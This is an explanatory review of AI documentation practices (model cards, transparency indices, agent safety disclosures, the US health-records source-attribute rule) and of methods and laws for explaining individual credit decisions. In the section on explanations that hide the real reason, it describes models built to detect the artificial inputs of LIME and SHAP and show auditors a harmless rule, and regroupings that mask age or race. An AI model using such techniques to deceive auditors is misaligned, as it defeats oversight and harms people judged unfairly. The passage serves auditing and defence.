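Most model cards are voluntary, and many are nearly empty. In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, using data from 2022. About 74% included information on training, but only 17% covered limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. Developers seem to document training much more readily than limitations. Popular models were better documented. Yang, Liang and Zou found the same pattern for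 datasets in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), which studied 7,433 dataset cards on the site. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

Companies that train the largest models can be popular without being open, though. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a company's flagship model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. The average score was 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models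 and with what effect. They often published test results, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall in 2025 may have come from the researchers rewriting the indicators and adding companies. But some of it is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that companies which wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort. A company can also earn a point by describing a bad practice, because the index measures disclosure rather than quality.

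For agents, the gaps in documentation are larger on safety than on other topics. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public sources and correspondence with developers to fill in 45 fields for each. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine developers' agents had published capability test scores, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.

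A company may have run a test even if the field for it is empty. Staufer and colleagues did no testing, and only four developers made substantive comments during the four weeks they had to correct the entries. The count is still good evidence of what a customer could find out before buying. Business platforms, which companies use to build agents for their own staff or clients, did worst, with 66% of safety fields empty. Their makers often leave the safeguards to the customer, who then has to choose them without knowing how the product behaved in tests.

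### The American health-records rule

One remedy for half-empty voluntary documents is to make them mandatory, as the United States tried to do in medicine. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health-records software, which hospitals need for certain Medicare programmes. According to ONC's survey for 2021, cited in the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals had certified systems, so a condition of certification reaches almost all of them.

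In January 2024 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule and its repeal, these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data its developers trained it on, how well it performed, and how they would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors and nurses to tell their managers and suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

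A year later, under a new administration, ONC proposed to abolish the source attribute requirements. The proposal, HTI-5, appeared on 29 December 2025, and the California Department of Justice (2026) summarised ONC's reasons in an objection two months later. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information, that the expected savings had not appeared, that other healthcare technology companies had no such duty, and that removing the requirements would encourage innovation. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at a source attribute.

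California replied that hospitals needed the information even if bedside staff did not read it. In an inquiry the state opened in 2022, many hospitals reported that they had little insight into how a tool worked and relied on suppliers' assurances that it was unbiased. The state also cited a 2019 study in *Science* of a program that chose patients for extra care. The program used patients' healthcare costs to estimate their medical need, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they had less access to care and therefore lower costs. A purchasing committee that reads "predicts future cost" on a model card can spot this kind of flaw before the hospital uses the program.

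The office relied on a lack of public reports about who opens a page inside hospital software. That is thin evidence, because one would expect few such reports even if people did open the page. California's evidence came from an inquiry that began before the duty existed, so it shows that hospitals wanted better information, but not that the 31 attributes provided it. Neither side had measured whether hospitals that read the cards bought better tools.

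ONC finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed, but went ahead with removing the model card requirements. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the duties to display source attributes, keep them up to date and manage the tools' risks. Most commenters on the model cards had opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

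The duty will therefore have lasted just under two years. A hospital that wants the same facts in 2027 can still require them in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody on staff who knows what to ask for.

### How an accurate document becomes wrong

Some documents are false from the start. The California Department of Justice mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. More often, an honest document becomes inaccurate because something changes after it is written.

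An update is the simplest change that can put a card out of date. If the firm releases version 2.2 of the lending rule, with 50 points off for a missed payment instead of 40, the card for version 2.1 gives the wrong error rates for the rule in use. A developer can issue a new card with each release, but has to remember to do so. This doesn't work for systems that keep learning in use, because they change between releases. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, point out that most existing standards assume a developer can fix a system's requirements before operation and test against them. A system that adapts afterwards may no longer be the one the developer tested, so they call for checks that continue while it runs.

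The data can also change while the model stays the same. If the government lets borrowers postpone repayments during a recession and banks stop recording these as missed, a zero for missed payments no longer means what it meant in the training data, and more people who will default pass the lender's unchanged formula. Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, which greatly overstated how well the model worked in Michigan, where the figure was 0.63 and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

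A document written before use also omits uses that its author did not foresee. The firm's card rules out using the model to choose tenants, but it doesn't mention deciding which existing customers should get a higher credit limit, because nobody at the firm thought of it. The 11% error rate came from people applying for small loans and may be far off for people who already have one. The problem is much worse for general-purpose models, because their developers can test only a small fraction of what customers will do with them.

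Averages are a harder problem to fix than the earlier ones, because they can mislead even when the document is current and the system is used as intended. The lender's card gives an overall error rate of 11%, but the rate was 18% for young borrowers, who made up only a fifth of the test loans. It may be higher still for young people who have recently moved to the country and have almost no credit history. The firm could divide its test data further, but each group would be smaller and its error rate less reliable. Even then, no group would consist solely of one particular applicant, such as a 27-year-old with an income of 30,000 euros, a missed payment and 60% utilisation, whose loan the firm had not yet refused when it wrote the card.

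## How is a single decision explained, and is the explanation true?

To learn why she scored 530, the applicant needs an explanation produced after the rule has scored her. This is easy if programmers wrote the system's goals and rules by hand, because the system can record which rules it applied and list them on request. It is hard if a training program set millions of weights, because there is no such list and someone has to infer the reasons, usually by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes.

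### Reasons from a program's own trace

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The "why did you do that?" button*, built a version of the function that IEEE 7001 requires at level 3 for users of robots. It works for robots whose main decisions come from a program in Gwendolen, a specialised programming language. Such a program contains goals, plans and beliefs (stored statements about the world). Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When the trigger occurs and the condition holds, the program can select the plan and carry out its steps.

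The software logs these events in a trace. When a user asks why the robot did something, the software searches the trace backwards for the latest plan that contained the action, and then for the belief that satisfied the plan's condition. That belief may have come from a sensor, another plan or the program's starting state. In one example, a user who asks why a robot lifted some rubble can click on the belief that the robot was at position (5, 5) to see where that belief came from. Each application has its own dictionary for turning code into English.

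This kind of answer is about as trustworthy as an explanation can be, because it consists of the events that led to the action. If a faulty sensor made the robot believe it was at (5, 5), the explanation correctly reports that the robot acted on that false belief, which can reveal the mistake. The explanation can also leave out what the user wants to know. When several plans apply, Gwendolen by default chooses the one that comes first in the program, and the trace doesn't include the programmer's reason for that order.

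Koeman and colleagues also tried the software on a program that chooses a drone's route between the legs of an oil rig, depending on the wind and the tolerance for risk. The program's developers thought the explanations would help the drone's operators, but no operators took part. The researchers call the software a prototype that still needs a full evaluation.

The button cannot answer "why didn't you...?", which is a serious gap. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of research on robots, cites several studies in which people's questions about plans took the form "why did you do this instead of that?" People often leave out the alternative. Only 28% of the why-questions collected from users for *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) stated the contrast explicitly, for instance by asking why a robot had picked an orange and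 no other fruit.

The applicant's question also has an unspoken contrast. She wants to know why she scored 530 when other people scored higher, and the answer depends on which people she is compared with.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Each input to a model, such as income, is a *feature*. A *feature attribution* explains a model's output by dividing it among the features. Many attributions use *Shapley values*, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members, and the amount divided is the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score.

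Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40,000 euros, 0.5 missed payments and 30% utilisation, and so scores 600 + 40 − 20 − 30 = 590. Replacing these values one at a time with the refused applicant's lowers the score to 580 after income, 560 after missed payments and 530 after utilisation. The attributions are therefore −10 for income, −20 for missed payments and −30 for utilisation, which add up to the −60 gap between the two applicants' scores.

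The order of the replacements makes no difference with the lender's rule, but it does in most learned models, because features interact. Suppose the rule took off another 30 points if someone has missed a payment and also uses more than half of their credit. The refused applicant now scores 500, while someone who earns 40,000 euros, has missed no payments and uses 30% of their credit scores 610. If the missed payment goes in before the utilisation, it lowers the score by 40 points and the utilisation lowers it by 60, because the utilisation triggers the penalty. In the opposite order, the utilisation lowers the score by 30 points and the missed payment by 70.

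Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. It comes to −55 for the missed payment, −45 for utilisation and −10 for income, which add up to the gap of −110. In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term f(S) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For the missed payment, *S* can be empty, income alone, utilisation alone or both, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The corresponding changes in score are −40, −40, −70 and −70, and their weighted average is −55.

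The calculation soon takes a lot of computing because it needs the model's output for every set of features. Three features need 8 runs of the model and twenty need 1,048,576. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's features into six blocks, so that 64 runs are enough for each reference applicant. The resulting explanation is less detailed. If the credit card block counted heavily against an applicant, she still doesn't know whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

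SHAP, the most widely used software for this purpose, usually estimates the values from a sample of the possible sets of features, or uses shortcuts that work only for certain models, such as decision trees. A model can't run with an input such as income left blank, so SHAP replaces each feature it leaves out with values from a reference group. It therefore always uses a reference group, whether or not the applicant is told which one.

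### Two references and two main reasons

The lender could also compare the refused applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose these people have, on average, an income of 35,000 euros, no missed payments and 80% utilisation, which gives a score of 555.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Applicants just above the pass mark | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
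| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 40 | −10 | 35 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −20 | 0 | −40 |
| Credit utilisation (per cent) | 60 | 30 | −30 | 80 | +20 |
| Score | 530 | 590 | −60 | 555 | −25 |

The applicant's main problem is utilisation when she is compared with the average applicant. If she is compared instead with people who barely passed, her utilisation counts in her favour and the missed payment accounts for more than the whole gap. The rule and the applicant are the same in both comparisons, and both sets of numbers are correct.

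Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the law nor the regulation defines a principal reason well. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB) lets lenders pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Lenders may also use any method that produces substantially similar results to either.

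So two American lenders with the same rule could refuse the same woman and give different main reasons in their letters, one her utilisation and the other her missed payment. The commentary also prohibits leaving out any principal reason, but whether utilisation was a reason at all depends on the comparison. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her either. For example, the CFPB says a letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short".

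The comparison with people who just passed seems closer to what she wants to know, since those people got loans. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) also takes its reference points from accepted applicants. But in this example, a letter comparing her with people who just passed would leave out utilisation, even though reducing it to 40% is the easiest way for her to pass. The mathematics doesn't determine which comparison to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* considers two ways of picking reference applicants from those who passed and states that neither follows from the Shapley rule.

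### Fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the best-known alternative to SHAP. It approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that needs to be accurate only for cases similar to the applicant's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's data with small random changes.
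2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results, with a preference for formulas that use few features.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(x′) [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the model, x′ is one of the copies, π(x′) is the copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in the winning formula are the explanation.

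The lender's rule is already linear, so without the penalty LIME would recover it: plus 1 point for each thousand euros of income, minus 40 for each missed payment and minus 1 for each percentage point of utilisation. These numbers are slopes, which predict what a small change would do to the score, whereas Shapley values account for the distance from a reference. The slopes also depend on the units. If the firm recorded utilisation as a fraction instead of a percentage, its slope would be −100 instead of −1, larger in size than the slope for missed payments. The software has to put the features on a common scale before anyone can rank them.

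Someone must also choose how close LIME's copies should be to the original applicant. In the version of the rule with the extra penalty above 50% utilisation, the slope is −1 if all the copies have a utilisation between 55% and 65%. If they range from 30% to 90%, some fall below 50% and avoid the penalty, so the fitted slope is steeper. Nothing in the model determines which range is right. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same applicant can also give different answers, a weakness that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit models, describes as well documented. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in its own comparison.

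### Searching for a change that would have passed

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the result. If *f* is the model, *t* is the pass mark and the applicant's data *x* gives f(x) < t, then a counterfactual is any x′ for which f(x′) ≥ t. A search program tries altered versions of her data to find one that passes and is as close as possible to the original. For the refused applicant, any one of these changes would have been enough: utilisation of 40% (a score of 550), no missed payment (570) or an income of 50,000 euros (550).

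Combinations of changes also work, such as an income of 40,000 euros and utilisation of 50%. All of these statements are true, but a letter listing every one would be useless, so the writer has to choose. Choosing the smallest change requires deciding whether 20 percentage points of utilisation is a bigger change than one missed payment or 20,000 euros a year. The writer also decides which features may change. The applicant can't undo a missed payment and is unlikely to get a pay rise of two-thirds, but she may be able to pay off some of her debt. A lender that wanted to help her would therefore tell her about utilisation, but so would one that wanted to avoid an argument about whether one missed payment deserves 40 points.

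In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer respond to a European Court of Justice ruling that favoured "what if" information over disclosure of the formula. They argue that if only the scoring company can run the model, it can pick the examples that make its decisions look best, and neither the applicant nor an independent observer can easily detect this.

An accurate counterfactual can also be bad advice. If the applicant lowers her utilisation to exactly 40% but her income falls by 1,000 euros in the meantime, she scores 549 and the lender refuses her again. She does know that going below 40% can only help, whereas with a complicated model she might pass at 40% and fail at 35%. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls such counterfactuals unstable and notes that the people who receive them cannot tell. It suggests attaching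 a card that states the conditions under which the advice holds. In its example, based on old German loan data, the advice holds only while the applicant opens no checking account and keeps more than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. A letter that attributes a loan refusal to low income may sound reasonable, but it is unfaithful if the model never used income. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that faithfulness should matter in American law because a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic such as race.

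Researchers can't read the true reasons for a decision directly from a large neural network, so they usually test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. They change the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes as much as the explanation implies. One common measure, described in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the attributions match the model's behaviour completely.

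On tests like these, the popular methods do better than chance, but often not by much. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaced the top features with their averages and correlated the size of each attribution with the change in the model's score. For neural networks, the average correlation over four datasets was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.28 for LIME. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a different measure, on which random attributions score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality, where eleven chemical measurements overlap heavily. Because LIME scored far below SHAP in the first study and slightly above it in the second, a lender can't choose between methods using a general ranking.

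Some of the variation comes from the tests. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) applied a removal test to a model built with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. The result was about 0.62 whether the test removed the 3 features that SHAP ranked highest or the top 82. This could mean either that the model relied almost entirely on those three features or that the test can't tell important features from unimportant ones.

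A more basic problem is that a faithfulness score depends on the tester's choice of reference. If a tester replaces the refused applicant's features one at a time with the average applicant's, her score under the lender's rule rises by 10 points for income, 20 for missed payments and 30 for utilisation. The attributions against the average applicant have the same sizes, so their correlation with these changes is 1. The attributions against people who just passed have sizes of 5, 40 and 20, so their correlation is only 0.43. Both explanations are exactly true of the rule, but the second scores lower because the tester used a different reference. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the tester states the reference and it matches the one in the explanation.

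### Explanations that hide the real reason

Those tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat. Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could fool LIME and SHAP. Using data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, they built models that decided real cases purely by a sensitive characteristic such as race or gender. LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. The models could usually detect the artificial cases and applied a harmless rule to them. As a result, the explanations mostly pointed to harmless features, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

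A regulator who can only submit inputs and read outputs should therefore not accept a LIME or SHAP result that shows no bias as proof that a company doesn't discriminate. The experiment is not evidence that an honest lender's explanations are false, because someone has to build the trick. The trick also doesn't change the biased decisions about real people, so an auditor who has those decisions and knows each person's race or gender can find the bias by counting refusals in each group. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence for the explanation methods.

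A company can also distort an explanation without changing the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that worries SHAP will expose age as the reason for refusing a 30-year-old. The lender sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before running SHAP. An age of 30 is unusual among its customers, but being under 50 is not, so age now seems to matter much less. For one person in American census data, grouping ages into 12 bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging certain racial categories reduced the apparent importance of race to nearly zero.

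This is more worrying than a purpose-built deceptive model because analysts often group ages for good reasons. It is less clear how often ordinary grouping does harm. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping numbers into bands materially changed the SHAP attributions for a large majority of cases, but hardly changed the ranking of the features. With LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than the grouping did. The ranking matters most to an applicant because a refusal letter normally lists factors without numbers. The danger seems to come mainly from someone who tries several groupings and keeps the most flattering one. Hwang and colleagues want guidelines on such choices, and a lender that had to fix its groups before seeing any explanation would find it much harder to cheat.

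### When two methods disagree

Honest analysts often run two explanation methods and get two different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They minded when the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave conflicting results on whether a feature had helped or hurt, but not when only the numbers differed.

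The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk category from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German loan data with 20 features. It was worst for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches of a picture, but methods that scored single pixels disagreed with one another.

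Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide, which is a poor basis for a letter to an applicant.

These results rule out treating any single attribution as *the* reason for a decision. The methods may still be correct, because they may measure different things. For the lender's rule, missed payments have the largest LIME slope, while utilisation has the largest Shapley value against the average applicant. Both are correct, but for different purposes. An analyst should use the slope to estimate the effect of another missed payment, and the Shapley values to explain how this applicant differs from the average. Few of the people in the study seem to have chosen a method on that basis.

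*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, and treating explanations as one signal alongside other checks. This would make an analyst's job easier, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since two methods that rely on similar artificial cases can make the same mistake.

### The limits of attribution

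Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions cannot be answered with any feature attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature parts, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own part alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

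Suppose that someone wants to use an attribution to find out whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Call the chance of a correct answer *specificity* when the truth is "raise" and *sensitivity* when it is "lower". Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each. In fact, anyone who ignores the model altogether can get any pair of values that adds up to 1. The theorem states that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks,

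specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst-case values over all the models that behave in the relevant way. An attribution alone therefore can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof works because an attribution depends partly on how the model scores the reference group, which may be very different from the applicant. For example, one model might give 30 points for an income of 30,000 euros, 35 for 35,000 and 30 again for 40,000, while another gives 30 for any income in that range. Against a reference income of 40,000 euros, the refused applicant's income of 30,000 has an attribution of zero in both models. Someone who saw only that zero could not tell which model had scored her, even though a raise of 5,000 euros would add 5 points to her score in the first model and none in the second.

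The theorem does not apply to linear models, but a careless reader can still misread their attributions. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's utilisation had an attribution of +20 because it was 20 percentage points lower than theirs. A reader might mistake the positive number for a reason to borrow more. Dividing +20 by −20 gives the true slope, −1 point for each percentage point of utilisation. This division always works in a linear model, but a neural network may have no single slope to recover.

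Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained models, because a worst-case result may not apply to the models people use in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They then tested how well each method could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and how well it could identify features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

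Together, the theorem and the experiments are a strong argument against using SHAP to advise applicants or to claim that a model ignores some feature. SHAP can still be used for its original purpose, dividing the gap between two scores exactly, provided that the reader knows what the reference was and doesn't take the result as a forecast. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* similarly treats an attribution as evidence about a model rather than an exact record of it.

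*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some of the features are correlated, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. It proposes neural networks that form such groups as part of their calculation. A lender using this approach might report "your existing debts" as one reason instead of attributing the decision separately to balance, limit and utilisation.

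Anyone with access to the model has a simpler remedy. They can decide exactly what question needs an answer, then run the model until the answer is clear. To find out whether a raise of 5,000 euros would help the applicant, they can enter 35,000 and look at the score. Harder questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 would be enough to check ten features for sensitivity to small changes, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect, as long as the model's output doesn't change too abruptly. A company can easily do this, but an applicant who has only a letter can't run the model at all. Langenbucher and Bauer would give access to a neutral body, probably a public one, which would examine the model directly and send people standardised explanations on request. The company could then keep its formula secret without also controlling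 how its decisions are explained.

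## What must people be told about a decision on their own case, and does it help them?

An applicant who has only a refusal letter depends on what the law requires the company to put in it. That duty comes mainly from the GDPR in the European Union and a 1970s credit law in the United States. Both laws entitle her to reasons, but not automatically to the formula used to make the decision.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

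The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that cost 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells such assessments. When CK asked how the firm had assessed her, it disclosed a score that showed very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". This did not explain why her ability to pay was in doubt.

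Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about its method. The firm went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused because it thought the firm had already done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to hand over. The expert listed:

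- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance which ages count alike;
- a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The last item was meant to let CK check the others. If the formula she received could not produce the scores on the list, it was the wrong formula. But those scores were other people's data, which the GDPR also protects. The Vienna court believed that no one could verify the firm's account without everything the expert had listed, and it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

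Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that this gives them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, even if the company's system is complicated. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The judges suggested that a company could instead show how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

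The words "actually applied" matter most in CK's case. If Dun & Bradstreet gave the phone company a worse assessment than the one it disclosed to her, it must explain the worse one and why the two differ.

The judgment did not get CK her phone contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes. When it ruled, more than five years had passed since an Austrian court first found in CK's favour, and few people would pursue a phone contract for that long.

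### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave no right to an explanation of a specific decision. It mentions one only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. Selbst and Powles disagreed, and the Court of Justice mostly agreed with them. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people can't effectively use their Article 22 right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. Wachter did not oppose explanations, though. Later in 2017, she and two colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily offer counterfactual explanations, which are much like what the judges suggested.

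The right applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If a loan officer seriously weighs the score of 530 against the rest of the file, the refusal probably falls outside the article. But a scoring company isn't exempt merely because someone else sends the refusal. Langenbucher and Bauer explain that the judgment reaffirms a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the Court treated calculating a score as an automated decision in itself. The lender in that case relied heavily on the score.

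The invented lender could satisfy the judgment with a short letter. It could tell the applicant that it used her income of 30,000 euros, her one missed payment and her 60% utilisation. It could add that she scored 530 and needed 550, and that she would have passed with either 40% utilisation or no missed payment.

Such a letter would also expose some mistakes. Suppose an employee typed 60% for an applicant whose real utilisation was 35%. Her correct score is 600 + 30 − 40 − 35 = 555, which is a pass. She can catch the error if the letter includes the figure "60%", but probably not if the only reason given is that she uses too much of her credit.

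The applicant will find it much harder to check whether the explanation is true. The judges held that people may see the personal data a company holds on them, including a credit profile it has created, and check that it is correct. They did not require the explanation to contain enough information for the person to verify it, although the Vienna court had asked about this. A lender that sent her a false account of its rule would break the law, but she might never find out.

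This makes it riskier to let the scoring company choose its own counterfactuals, as Langenbucher and Bauer warn. They also think the judges had the wrong reader in mind. An ordinary customer may not understand a formula, but an expert working for her could test it and help her sue.

Their warning is convincing. Their point about experts is right in principle but somewhat overstates the ruling. The judges held that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, but they did not rule out letting people outside the company see it.

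### When a company pleads a trade secret

Austrian law used to deny people access to their data, as a rule, if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must now give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, but the company's secrets can't justify telling the person nothing.

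The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls this a welcome first step. In most EU countries, people could already see the data in their credit reports, but the agencies would not reveal how much each item counted.

Langenbucher and Bauer think counterfactuals seldom put a real secret at risk, because an explanation of one score rarely lets anyone reconstruct a whole model. That is true of a complicated model but not of the lender's rule. If the applicant learns that she would have scored 550 with 40% utilisation, 570 with no missed payment and 550 with an income of 50,000 euros, she can work out all three weights and then the starting figure of 600. The lender can avoid this by leaving out the scores and telling her only which changes would have led to a pass.

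The procedure helps someone like CK mainly by letting an authority compare the company's explanation with the real calculation. But it helps only people who complain, and someone given a plausible false explanation has little reason to complain.

### Other European rights to an explanation

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a more specific right. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the customer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and for a person to review it. This applies even when only part of the check is automated, so the lender can't avoid the duty by having a loan officer look at the score. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* links Article 18 to the judgment.

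Article 86 of the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed uses, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

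Article 86 has three limits. It leaves out systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic. Other EU or national laws can make further exceptions. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for borrowers, who have the GDPR and the new credit directive. It should matter more to a job applicant whom a human recruiter rejected after reading an AI system's ranking.

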